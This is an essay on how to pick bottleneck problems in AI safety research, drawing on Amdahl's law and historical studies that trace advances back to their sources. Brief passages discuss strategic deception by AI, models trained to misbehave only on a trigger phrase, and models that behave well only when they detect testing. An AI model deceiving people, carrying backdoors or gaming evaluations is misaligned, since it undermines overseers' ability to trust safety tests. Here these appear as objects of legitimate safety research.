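# Choosing bottleneck problems in AI safety research with evidence on enabling discoveries

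## What makes a research problem a bottleneck?

A bottleneck problem is an unsolved research problem that holds back work on many others. The idea matters wherever people have more problems than they can work on, as in AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. A researcher may have two or three years to give to one question. A funder can support more projects but still turns most applicants away. The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute supports together with other governments, companies and philanthropies, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. It received over 800 applications from 42 countries, according to Griffin (2026) in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*. One way to choose is to ask which problem, once solved, would help most with the rest.

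Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* divides it into two goals, preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them and designing systems that do not attempt them. Interpretability is research into what a trained model is computing internally. This is hard to see because developers train a model on data instead of writing its workings line by line. Scalable oversight covers methods for judging AI work that people cannot reliably check unaided, such as having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Model evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it tends to behave, usually before release.

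These areas depend on one another. A team at the ELLIS Institute (2026), funded by the Alignment Project, is studying test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model with that ability might behave well only during the test, so the problem affects every safety claim based on an evaluation.

### Direct value and enabling value

The direct value of solving a problem is the good the solution does apart from its effect on other research. Its enabling value is the good it does by making other problems solvable or faster to solve. Most solutions have both, but the proportions vary widely.

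Research on deception shows the contrast between direct and enabling value. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) considers tools for detecting strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. A reliable detector would have plenty of direct value, since a company could use it to catch deception by a deployed model. It would also have enabling value, because researchers could give it to the systems in a debate. But testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks them. They call the design of such tests "the primary bottleneck" for progress in deception research. Labelled examples don't themselves stop a model from deceiving anyone, so practically all of their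 value is enabling.

An important problem is not necessarily a bottleneck. Chatbots tend to flatter their users, and Smith and colleagues mention the concern that this amplifies delusional thinking in vulnerable people. Stopping the flattery would do direct good, but developers can measure it by observing the chatbots' behavior and train against it, and little other safety research seems to depend on their success. Difficulty doesn't make a problem a bottleneck either. A great deal of research may depend on a dull and fairly easy task, such as cleaning up a dataset, and none on solving a very hard problem. Neglect is also an ambiguous sign, since few people may work on a problem either because the field has overlooked it or because not much depends on it.

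### How one problem can depend on another

Suppose that a solution to problem A would help with problem B. How much it would help depends on the kind of dependence.

In the strictest case, A is a bottleneck for B because B is impossible without it. *Bottlenecks, Known and Unknown*, an essay by a theoretical physicist, gives the example of the top quark. Discovering it took a machine on the scale of Fermilab, the American particle accelerator laboratory, and the essay points out that the Victorians could neither have built nor paid for one, however ingenious they were.

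More often, B needs either A or a substitute for A. The Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for over 160 years, roughly states that the distribution of prime numbers never strays far from an expected pattern. Much of number theory depended on it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that "the vast majority of consequences of RH already follow from quasi-RH." A year earlier, anyone mapping how results in number theory depend on each other would have put the full hypothesis at the centre, even though the weaker statement was enough for most of the results that relied on it.

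Finally, A may only make B faster. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, remarks that inverting the matrix for one large statistical regression would take an economist a lifetime by hand and takes a computer a minute. This looks like the weakest form of dependence and can be the easiest to underrate. According to *Bottlenecks, Known and Unknown*, theoretical physicists have many ideas that they could check but do not, because the calculation is too laborious for an idea that may lead nowhere. When calculation gets easier, they check more of these ideas, and some of the checks suggest others. A survey asking researchers where they are stuck would probably miss this kind of bottleneck, because they would not report being stuck on ideas they had never tried to check.

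The kind of dependence can also change. Smith and colleagues go through five ways of doing without clean examples of strategic deception:

- detecting statements that the model itself believes false, whatever its intent;
- taking labels from the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers;
- training models to deceive on purpose, so as to study them;
- collecting cases of deception that arise in ordinary use;
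- hoping that detectors trained on simple cases will carry over to complex ones.

They judge these valuable but insufficient alone. Yet they accept that labels from written reasoning are sound for current models, and doubt only that this will last. Deception research therefore has a partial substitute for the missing examples now, but may come to depend on them more strictly as models change. A dependency graph uses the same arrow from A to B whether A helps solve B or is needed to solve it, so ranking problems by counting arrows misses this difference.

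### Amdahl's law

How much does the whole gain when one part of it gets faster? The standard answer comes from computing, where Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a machine helps only with the part of a job that the processors can share. If p is the share of total time that a stage takes, and s is how many times faster that stage becomes, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the new total time as a fraction of the old. The untouched stages still take 1 − p, and the improved stage now takes p/s.

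In an imaginary 100-week project, a team spends 60 weeks assembling labelled examples, 30 running experiments and 10 writing up. If a new method makes the assembly ten times faster, that stage shrinks to 6 weeks and the project to 46, a speed-up of 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. If the team could instead eliminate the writing-up, the project would still take 90 weeks, a speed-up of only 1.11. However fast the assembly becomes, the other 40 weeks remain, so speeding it up can never make the project more than 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times faster.

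| Stage | Weeks before | Weeks after | Share of total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling examples | 60 | 6 | 13% |
| Running experiments | 30 | 30 | 65% |
| Writing up | 10 | 10 | 22% |
| Whole project | 100 | 46 | 100% |

The experiments are now the bottleneck. Halving the time they take would speed up the project by a factor of 1.48, compared with 1.18 before the improvement. A list of priorities therefore goes out of date as soon as someone solves the problem at the top.

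The bottleneck in mathematics may recently have moved from producing proofs to understanding them. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI system Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and it passed the checks within a day. No human had read it through. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that producing mathematics may no longer be a significant bottleneck. Understanding is now scarce. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao calling for less emphasis on generating proofs and more on "proof digestion", which includes exposition and refereeing.

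*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly finds, in an economic model of AI research, that if the tasks only people can do shrink too slowly, they take up a growing share of the cost and eventually determine the pace of research. Ordinary science has many such slow stages. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists legal agreements over data that take many months, visa delays, and revisions after peer review that can take years.

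Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed job whose stages follow one another. Research fields are less rigid, and how much it helps to speed up one stage depends on the assumptions. In a factory, all the stations on a line work at once and the slowest sets the rate of output. Eliyahu Goldratt's business novel *The Goal* (1984) is set in such a factory, and Lui, in *Identify Your Bottleneck*, summarizes its lesson as that an improvement anywhere except at the bottleneck is an illusion. Speeding up a minor station on such a line gains nothing, whereas Amdahl's formula would still predict a small gain. Gustafson's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts with Amdahl's, is more hopeful because people with more capacity may take on more problems in the same time instead of finishing the same job sooner.

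Jones puts several of these possibilities on one scale. In his model, progress in a field is an average of the output of its research tasks, and a single parameter, θ, sets the type of average. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, and a very productive task can fully make up for a poor one. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the low values and is also the form of Amdahl's law. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the average approaches the output of the least productive task. If two equally weighted tasks each start with an output of 1 and the output of one grows without limit, the ordinary average also grows without limit, but the harmonic mean never exceeds 2.

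Jones reports that in 2019 he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. This is fair evidence that strong bottlenecks are common in research. But the estimates came from differences in the people on each team, so applying them to tools or solved problems requires an extra assumption.

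The model also accounts for the resources that a solution frees. Suppose tasks that take up a third of a research budget become infinitely productive. Amdahl's formula, with p at one third, gives a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25, because the money those tasks no longer need goes to the remaining ones and multiplies progress by 1.5 again. A safety funder would get the second gain only if the people released from one problem could work on the next, and specialists often cannot.

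Nobody has measured p for a whole field. The formula is still a useful check on enthusiasm because it focuses on the share of the delay that a problem accounts for, and fame is a poor guide to that share. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, contributed to a Nobel Prize, but Jones cites it as a radical gain at a narrow set of tasks that does not by itself speed up drug design very much.

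### Three tests for a bottleneck

Three questions help decide whether a problem is a bottleneck. Does it hold up work on other problems? Can people proceed with that work by assuming an answer to it or using a substitute? Would the solution have come soon anyway?

Evidence that a problem is holding up other work has to come from the work it is supposedly holding up. Smith and colleagues look for it in existing tests of deception detectors. For some of these tests, other researchers had trained models to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears. Such a model may be deceiving strategically, or it may have learned something closer to a reflex. Unless someone can tell which, a detector's success on it proves little about strategic deception, which is the dangerous case. This is good evidence of a hold-up, though a narrower one than the word "bottleneck" suggests. Researchers continue to build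 and publish detectors, but they cannot establish that the detectors would work on the kind of deception that worries them most.

Fields differ a good deal in whether researchers can assume the answer to an open problem and keep working. According to Yates, mathematicians derived hundreds of results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Judged by the number of results that depended on it, the hypothesis was an enormous bottleneck, yet a century of work went ahead without a proof. The proof in November had real enabling value because it turned those conditional results into theorems, but mathematicians had already done the work of deriving them. Safety researchers can use the same method up to a point. They can design a monitoring scheme on the assumption that a good deception detector will exist, and much of the design may survive, but they cannot safely release a dangerous model on that assumption.

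The remaining question is what would have happened without the discovery, including how soon someone else would have made it. A solution deserves credit for how much sooner it makes later work possible. The full Riemann hypothesis implies the weaker one, and Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis came 45 days after OpenAI's announcement. If the October proof did not help Alpöge, it saved about six weeks for results that follow from either hypothesis.

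Hardly anyone could have known this in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. A funder relying on that date would have expected the weaker result to be useful for about nine years before the proof superseded it. No human rival was obviously about to finish either. Alessandro Maria Masullo had a 940-page manuscript on a separate approach, but he said it was far from ready.

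Neglect matters because the fewer people work on a problem, the longer its solution is likely to be delayed if one of them stops. But AI systems now do some of the work, which makes the delay harder to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated that if AI systems came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects, there would be an 18% chance of AI progress soon fitting six years of advances into two. A funder who takes that possibility seriously has to ask whether a grant would bring each problem's solution forward by years, or only by the months until an AI system could find it.

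## What do studies that trace advances back to their sources show?

One way to learn what enabling discoveries look like is to trace finished advances back to the research they needed. Three large American studies did this in the 1960s and 1970s, prompted by an argument over how much public money should go to basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular application in view. Their results differed widely. One found that 9% of the advances that went into new weapons came from science rather than technology. Another found that research with no application in mind supplied about 70% of the advances behind five inventions, and the third found that basic research supplied 62% of those behind ten improvements in heart and lung medicine. A British team that tried to check the medical figure in 2003 got between 2% and 21%.

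For someone looking for bottlenecks, the reasons these studies disagree matter more than their percentages, because anyone who traced advances in AI safety would face the same choices.

### How a trace works

To trace advances back to their sources, investigators choose a set of advances, work out what each one needed, and classify the sources, for example by the kind of research or by who paid for it. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, gives the fullest account of the procedure. It is the final report on a study of 20 American military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. Teams of scientists and engineers compared each system with its predecessor and looked for science or technology that the older one had not used. They asked the engineers responsible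 where the idea had come from, then asked whoever the engineers named, and so on back to the originator.

The teams counted each new idea they found along the way, together with the first test of whether it worked, as one research event. They had about three months for each system and documented 710 events in all. Colonel Raymond Isenson, who directed the project, estimated that a more exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many.

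The teams worked backwards from advances because pilot studies had suggested that people who contribute knowledge, especially at the more basic stages, seldom know many of the uses it will have. This is also a reason to be cautious about asking researchers which of their problems is the enabling one. But a trace always starts from a success, so the teams never came across equally promising research that led nowhere. This error, called hindsight selection, makes the sources of successes look easier to recognise than they were. In Hindsight, for instance, 61% of the events had the needs of a specific system as their objective, but nobody counted how much work of this kind failed, so we can't tell whether it is more likely than other research to produce advances.

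Spending totals provide a rough baseline for comparing funding sources. From 1945 to 1963 the Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology, and industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion. If the weapons had drawn evenly on this research, the department would have paid for about 60% of the events, but it paid, directly or indirectly, for about 94%. Research done close to a problem was apparently more likely to help with it, at least where the problem was as specialized as a guided missile. The comparison is imperfect because the department also chose the systems and its own staff did most of the tracing.

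### Many small advances

A single event, or a small group of events, rarely accounted for much of a system's improvement. A better howitzer took five to seven events, and the step from the first Minuteman missile to the second took about 50. For most systems, the teams found between 100 and 150 contributions made since 1945. Isenson thought the first atomic bomb would have been an exception, because it depended so much on a few discoveries by Einstein, Fermi and a handful of other physicists.

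This seems to count against the idea of a bottleneck, but the result depended heavily on the method of counting. Hindsight gave every event the same weight. Isenson defended this by asking what good the transistor, the small electronic switch and amplifier that replaced the vacuum tube, would have been in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors had still been large and leaky and the power had come from lead batteries. His example shows that the parts needed each other, much like the tasks in Jones's model, where the weakest one can limit the whole, but it doesn't show that they were equally valuable. If engineers could have found a better capacitor within a year but had no other route to a small amplifier, the computer would still have needed both, but only the lack of a transistor would have delayed it for long.

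Some discoveries did stand out once the teams asked how many systems relied on them. Four groups of scientific work were important in this way:

- information and filter theory, which deals with separating signals from noise;
- components for inertial guidance, which lets a missile track its own position without outside signals;
- rocket engines and propellants;
- the transistor and the miniature electronic parts that went with it.

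These are the closest the study comes to a list of enabling discoveries. Most of the work was independent of any particular weapon, but the people who guided it knew in detail what problems the design engineers had.

At least 20% of the events appeared in more than one of the 20 systems. The report also gives a figure of over 80% for events used in more than one weapon system anywhere, but this figure is less certain. The summary presents it as known, while the main text presents it as a belief, and there it refers to three or more applications outside the study. If the figure is roughly right, reuse alone is too common to identify a bottleneck, and one would have to ask how widely a discovery spread and how hard it was to replace.

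A less famous finding bears more directly on whether anyone can spot bottlenecks beforehand. Development of at least three systems, the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 transport aircraft, began after assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed, but the dates of the events show that it did not. About 41% of the events for Lance came after development had started, and for the second Minuteman the figure was 60%. The engineers had a definite object to build and good reason to list what it required, yet they missed much of it. Isenson's explanation was that engineers judge a new design by experience, and have to extrapolate further the more advanced it is. They discover a need for research when the extrapolation turns out to be too optimistic.

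Development went better for two naval mines, whose developers had spent longer on prototypes before committing to a final design. Systems developed this way typically had about a third as many unsolved problems when full development began. Building an early, crude version may therefore reveal what is missing more reliably than trying to predict it through discussion.

### How far back to look

The teams traced technology back only to when engineers had developed the previous system, or to about 1945 if that system had not used the technology. For science, they relaxed the rule and accepted some events from as early as 1935. Under these rules, 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science.

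The rules exclude anything the old and new weapons had in common, so a discovery on which both depended is not counted, even if much would have been impossible without it. Isenson acknowledged that the engineers relied constantly on Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, which they had learned as students, and that many of their most-used reference books were at least 15 years old. He warned readers not to treat the findings as a verdict on fundamental science, and doubted that anyone could have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics or how electrons behave in solids.

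The warning came after scientists had already attacked the interim results that Project Hindsight released in 1966. According to *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a news item from the time, federal officials dismissed the idea that the results were directly relevant to the usefulness of basic research in general. They were considering a similar study of how well federally supported research produced new concepts for basic science. That study would have come closer to measuring enabling value, because it would have started from advances in research rather than finished equipment.

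The best-known reply, the National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), also started from inventions. It traced five back to their origins: magnetic ferrites (ceramic magnets used in early computer memories), the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a technique for trapping molecules in a frozen gas). The electron microscope and matrix isolation are themselves research tools. The investigators sorted events into nonmission research, mission-oriented research, and development and application, and concluded that nonmission research had provided the origins of all five inventions.

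Some of the events dated from the 1850s. The history of ferrites began with crystal chemistry in 1895, included work in telecommunications, ceramics and magnetic theory, and led to a first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. Nonmission research made up about 70% of the events and peaked 20 to 30 years before the invention.

The timing of the events allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap between 9% and 70% comes from the longer window. Twenty years before an invention, 70% of the nonmission events had already happened, but only 38% of the mission-oriented ones. A study that looked back only 20 years would therefore miss most of the nonmission events and keep most of the mission-oriented ones. Nonmission research would then drop from about 70% of the events to about half. That is a large effect for one choice of date, but most of the gap remains.

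The choice of cases explains some of the remaining difference between the two studies. TRACES covered inventions that were new to the world and followed each one only until it first appeared, while most of the weapons in Hindsight were improved versions of something the services already had. It would not be surprising if the first video recorder relied more on new physics than a better howitzer did, since the howitzer might only need better steel.

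The results also depend on how each study labeled research. The military study counted research as "directed" if it addressed an identifiable general problem, while the civilian study counted it as mission-oriented only if it served a specific application. Studying semiconductors in the hope of a better amplifier, with no product in mind, could therefore count as directed in the first study but not as mission-oriented in the second. In the civilian study, a different team classified the events for each invention, so the meaning of its categories may also vary somewhat from case to case.

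### What counts as basic research

The medical study was also a reply to Hindsight. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson had said that the time had come for basic research "to zero in on the targets". Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two medical researchers, thought it was a mistake to apply lessons from weapons development to medicine. Their paper appeared in *Science* in 1976. Grant, Green and Mason (2003) reconstructed their methods in *From Bedside to Bench*.

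Comroe and Dripps asked 40 physicians to name the most important recent advances in heart and lung medicine, and had another 40 to 50 specialists vote on the list. The top ten included heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and the prevention of polio. They then worked with 144 consultants to list 137 "essential bodies of knowledge" that the advances had required. Open-heart surgery, for instance, needed blood typing, anticoagulants, anaesthesia, ways of preventing infection and a pump that could add oxygen to the blood. Comroe and Dripps examined about 4,000 articles and identified 529 as key.

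They called 62% of this work basic, but they defined the term broadly. Research was basic if the investigator tried to find the mechanism behind an effect as well as describe it. A study of why a heart drug works would qualify, even if its author was thinking of patients. Of the 62%, 25% was also clinically oriented and 37% had no stated clinical interest, with both figures being shares of all the work. For anyone who takes "basic" to mean research without an application in view, 37% is probably the better figure.

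The overall result also depended on which advances the specialists voted for. The share of key articles with no clinical orientation ranged from 16% for polio to 56% for new diagnostic methods.

In 1987 Richard Smith, later the editor of the *British Medical Journal*, called the study unscientific because readers could not tell how Comroe and Dripps had chosen the physicians and specialists, how many had declined to answer, or how the voting worked. He regretted that no bigger and better studies had followed.

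Grant and colleagues tried to trace the sources of advances in neonatal intensive care, the treatment of very premature or sick newborns. Choosing the advances went reasonably well. They surveyed doctors, nurses and other staff in three rounds. The last round went to 1,758 people in the UK, and 45% responded. Mechanical ventilation came first, followed by replacement surfactant, a substance that keeps immature lungs from collapsing, and antenatal steroids, which speed up a baby's lung development before a premature birth.

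They then tried to list what each advance had needed. With a strict definition of essential knowledge, they found much the same path every time, from a basic discovery through animal and human trials to clinical practice. With a looser definition, the list spread into statistics, engineering and research methods, with no obvious place to stop. They also could not find a way of selecting key papers that would lead another team to the same papers. They concluded that the original study, as reported, was not repeatable, reliable or valid. Anyone who lists what an AI safety problem depends on will also have to decide where the list ends.

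One study traced the sources of five neonatal advances through citations instead of experts' choices. It collected papers on the advances from 1995 to 1999, took the 5% of references that those papers cited most often, and repeated the step until it had four generations of papers. It classified each paper by the journal that published it, and reported that between 2% and 21% of the research was basic, although its own table gives 23% for the oldest papers on antenatal steroids.

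The new figures are more transparent than the old ones, but not clearly more accurate. Over a third of the papers were in journals that had no classification, yet they were still counted in the total. Without them, the basic share among the oldest generation ranges from about 3% for ultrasound to about 39% for surfactant. Comroe and Dripps would have counted a study of mechanisms in a clinical journal as basic, but this method could not, so the fairer comparison is with their 37%. On that comparison, the results for surfactant and steroids roughly agree with the older study, but the result for ultrasound does not. Grant and colleagues warned against reading too much into their results. An adviser who checked the newest papers on antenatal steroids found that a fifth were irrelevant.

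| Study | Starting points | What it counted | Nearest category to basic research | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 20 military systems, compared with predecessors | Research events, mostly since 1945 | Mathematics, theory and the study of natural phenomena | 9% |
| TRACES | Five new inventions | Research events since the 1850s | Research without special regard for its application | About 70% |
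| Comroe and Dripps | Ten heart and lung advances | Articles that experts judged essential | Any attempt to find a mechanism | 62% |
| Grant and colleagues | Five advances in neonatal care | Highly cited papers over four generations | Papers in basic-research journals | 2–21% |

### How long the lags are

The measured lag between a discovery and the later advance that uses it also depends on a study's method. Hindsight found that basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years from conception to use in a system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Because the search went back no further than 1935, it would have missed any discovery that went unused for 50 years, so the 20-year figure is best read as a minimum.

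Grant and colleagues measured the time between the median publication dates of their oldest and newest generations of papers. It was 13 years for surfactant, 17 for ventilation, steroids and ultrasound, and 21 for feeding through a vein. These lags are similar partly because the study stopped at four generations, and a fifth would have made every lag longer.

A single case can be more informative than these averages because it shows which stages took longest. In 1969 Liggins was studying how steroids trigger labour in sheep when he noticed that the treated lambs, though born early, had well-aerated lungs, while many untreated ones died because they could not breathe. A trial in women at risk of premature birth appeared three years later, in 1972, but the treatment did not become widespread until the 1990s. According to Grant and colleagues, doctors had known about it for some time, and it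 became standard only after a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the earlier trials.

An earlier discovery in sheep might have brought the treatment forward a little. For most of those decades, though, the discovery had already been made, but convincing evidence from all the trials together was scarce. When time is short, a funder would want to know which of these delays a project is likely to reduce.

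### What a search for bottlenecks can use

Traces are probably most useful where they overlap. If several advances with different histories lead back to the same method or result, we can see that it was widely used without deciding whether it was basic. Hindsight identified its four groups of scientific work this way. A safety researcher could similarly trace a dozen accepted results and see which sources recur. The answer would still depend on how far back the traces went. It also wouldn't show how soon someone else would have made the same discovery, which none of these studies measured.

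The recurring work in Hindsight doesn't fit neatly into either basic or applied research. It served no single weapon, but its leaders knew the engineers' problems. The Navaho missile programme was somewhat similar. The Air Force gave it specific but generous goals and let researchers try several approaches to guidance and propulsion, and other military projects made wide use of the results. In medicine, a quarter of the work that Comroe and Dripps counted was both basic and clinically oriented. These cases are suggestive evidence for research guided by a whole class of problems, but they don't establish a rule. Liggins began with labour in sheep, and Grant and colleagues point out that nobody could have predicted where the work would lead.

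Sometimes an advance depends on work from outside its field. The statistical methods that Richard Peto and colleagues developed for combining trials were essential in the steroid case, but a list of open problems in newborn care might well have left them out. Finding out whether new methods generally contribute this much to later research would take a larger sample than a handful of traces.

Experts can also misjudge work in their own field. Isenson's teams sampled important scientific contributions from people who were not recognized experts at the time. These researchers and their peers knew about each other's work but disagreed sharply about the approach that eventually proved useful. In each case the successful researcher broke away from the group and found new funding. Isenson concluded that every field should have more than one source of funding. Hindsight selection applies here too,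 because the teams had no reason to interview people who broke away and turned out to be wrong.

Finally, making an enabling discovery may cost much less than making it useful. In Hindsight, the median technological event that the Department of Defense funded cost about $45,000. Taking an idea from its first demonstration to the point where engineers could apply it cost, on average, about 15 times as much. A funder who pays for the solution to a bottleneck problem, but not for the work that makes it usable by others, may see little of its enabling value.

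## Do new methods and tools lead to more discoveries?

Historians and scientists have long disagreed about whether science advances mainly through new ideas or through new methods and instruments. The historian Thomas Kuhn concentrated on revolutions that began with a concept, such as Copernicus's and Darwin's, while the physicist Freeman Dyson thought tools had started more. According to *Role of Mathematics in Physical Sciences*, Kuhn listed seven major revolutions driven by concepts in the last 500 years, and Dyson counted about twenty driven by tools. Most of the revolutions Dyson counted were in biology and astronomy and relied on tools from physics.

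If Dyson was right, we may be able to find bottleneck problems quickly by looking for missing tools and funding people trying to build them. The evidence supports part of this. Researchers used tools in nearly every major discovery of the last century, and two studies with good comparison groups show that researchers build more on a useful tool or material once it becomes easier to get. It is much less clear that inventing a new tool usually leads to discoveries, because most research on this starts from tools that succeeded.

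### Tools in 761 major discoveries

Alexander Krauss, a researcher at the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, has made the most sustained case for tools in a series of papers and a book, *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026). The papers draw on one collection of discoveries, and *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) put the total at 761. Of these, 533 had won a Nobel Prize between 1901 and 2022, and the other 228 came from seven books that list the hundred greatest scientists and their discoveries across all fields and periods. For each discovery, Krauss recorded from the main publication whether the discoverers had made observations, run an experiment or tested a hypothesis, and which methods and instruments they had used.

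Textbooks usually present observation, hypothesis testing and experiments together as the scientific method, but only 71% of the discoveries involved all three. Observation featured in 94%, hypothesis testing in 81% and experiments in 75%. Einstein, for example, arrived at his law of the photoelectric effect without running an experiment. Krauss found that the discoveries all used a sophisticated method or instrument, which he called "a necessary condition for discovery in contemporary science".

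Every discovery qualified partly because the definition of a method or instrument is broad. It includes anything systematic that extends what people can sense or work out and is general enough for others to use on different questions. This covers lasers and centrifuges, but also statistics and mathematics. Statistical methods appeared in 62% of the discoveries. About 6% involved neither observation nor experiment, including Roger Penrose's mathematical proof about black holes and the Nash equilibrium in game theory, and these qualified because mathematics counts as a method. It is hard to think of a modern discovery that would not qualify.

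Tools themselves make up a large minority of prize-winning discoveries, according to two counts that use different categories. In a later paper, *Discovery tools*, Krauss (2026) classified 149 of the 533 prize-winning discoveries, or 28%, as new methods or instruments. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) examines the short phrases with which the Nobel Committee explains its awards, and classes 38% of them as instrumental, 46% as about kinds of things found in nature and 14% as general theory. Prize rules may lower the share for tools, because large teams build many modern instruments and the physics prize cannot go to an institution or to more than three people.

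### "Was used in" and "caused"

Suppose that 10,000 research projects all use statistics and ten of them make major discoveries. The ten successes do not show that statistics leads to more discoveries, because the other 9,990 projects used it too.

The same point can be put in terms of probability. Let D mean that a project ends in a major discovery, and T that it uses a certain kind of tool. Krauss's studies estimate P(T | D), the share of discoveries that used the tool. A funder wants P(D | T), the chance that a project with the tool will make a discovery. Bayes' theorem connects them:

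P(D | T) = P(T | D) × P(D) / P(T)

If every discovery used the tool, P(T | D) is 1. But if every failed project also used it, P(T) is 1 too, so P(D | T) equals P(D), and knowing that a project uses the tool doesn't help us predict whether it will lead to a discovery. To find out whether projects with the tool succeed more often, someone would have to count how many unsuccessful projects used it, and selecting cases in hindsight leaves those projects out.

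Even if projects with the tool succeed more often, the tool may not be the reason. Able and well-funded researchers tend to get the best equipment, and they might have made more discoveries anyway. Showing that the tool caused the difference requires estimating what the same researchers would have found without it, and how much later.

The details of a single case sometimes show whether a tool made a discovery possible. Detecting gravitational waves in 2015 required an instrument that could measure a change of about one ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. No earlier detector was sensitive enough, and Krauss reports that the discovery came in the same year as the improved detector. We can say with some confidence that the instrument made the discovery possible, because we know why the alternatives would have failed. To make a similar argument for statistics, we would have to go through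 each discovery and ask what the researchers could have done instead.

If a question had been open for decades and was answered soon after a new instrument appeared, the instrument was probably the missing part. In *Predictable serendipity* (2026), Krauss finds that discoverers reported a lucky moment in about one in six of more than 750 cases. He argues that these lucky discoveries came shortly after a new tool made the observation possible, and that other researchers with the same tool could have made them. X-rays, for instance, were discovered during experiments with a discharge tube. But this evidence on timing, too, comes only from instruments that succeeded. Krauss's argument also applies to the tools themselves, since perhaps many other people could have invented them.

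### Tools that succeeded

Krauss goes further and says that discoveries become much more likely when someone develops a major new tool. His main evidence is a close study of ten tools, including the electron microscope, the particle accelerator, X-ray diffraction and modern statistics. He chose the tools that researchers had used most often to make other prize-winning discoveries, with at least four discoveries per tool. This makes the claim nearly circular, because if a tool counts as major when it has led to discoveries, major tools will always lead to discoveries. A funder considering a proposal for an instrument does not yet know whether the instrument will be major.

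Krauss accepts part of this objection. He notes that many new methods may prove too limited to survive, and that we only see the ones that get published. Nobody seems to have compiled a record of the methods that failed.

Most inventors of the ten tools had run into a limit of an existing instrument. Theodor Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge because he could not learn enough about small particles with the ultramicroscope, and Arne Tiselius developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules in an electric field, partly to overcome the limits of the ultracentrifuge. Charles Townes was an exception, since he had no particular application in mind for the maser, the forerunner of the laser. The overall pattern suggests asking researchers what their present tools prevent them from doing. But nearly every experimenter could give an answer, and we do not know how often solving such a problem leads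 to a discovery.

Early versions were often cheap to develop. At 2025 prices, six of the ten cost less than $1,000 and the other four less than $10,000, though these figures seem to cover materials rather than salaries. Lawrence's first working accelerator cost about $470 and his scaled-up ones about $47,000. Similarly, the Hindsight study of weapons research found that demonstrating an idea cost much less than making it ready for use.

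The evidence about who invents such tools is weaker. Eight of the ten inventors had degrees in different fields, compared with 54% for other Nobel discoveries. But even if toolmakers were no more likely than other prizewinners to have such degrees, at least eight in a group of ten would have them about 9% of the time. Krauss also emphasizes that almost two-thirds of all 149 prize-winning methods came from outside the world's top 50 universities. The figure for Nobel discoveries apart from the ten leading tools is 62%, so toolmakers differ little from other prizewinners on this measure. The ranking also dates from 2021, while some of the inventions are a century old.

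He proposes new "methods labs" devoted to building research tools. His best examples of productive places are the Cavendish Laboratory at Cambridge and Bell Labs in the United States, but nobody founded either for that purpose. Their record is better evidence for putting toolmakers close to people with hard scientific problems than for giving toolmakers their own institution.

### Three million papers

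A study of ordinary research can avoid hindsight selection. In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) examined 3,117,335 articles published between 1980 and 2019 in the natural sciences, medicine, engineering and agriculture to find out how many were methods papers. A methods paper is one whose main contribution is a technique, instrument, algorithm or other tool for research.

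Nobody could read that many articles, so they trained a program to recognize methods papers from the words in titles and abstracts. They picked ten pairs of journals, each made up of a methods journal and a general journal in the same discipline. In physics, for example, they paired *Review of Scientific Instruments* with *Physical Review Letters*. The program used 180,454 papers to learn which words distinguished the two groups. It then gave each article in the main collection a probability of being a methods paper, and they counted anything above 0.5 as one.

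The program was right 93.9% of the time when tested on the journals. This is a good score, but it measures how well the program can tell one group of journals from another. A paper in *Physical Review Letters* that introduced an important new technique would have counted as ordinary in the training data. Krauss and colleagues acknowledge that the program can also make the opposite mistake, for example with a theoretical paper that introduces a statistical model.

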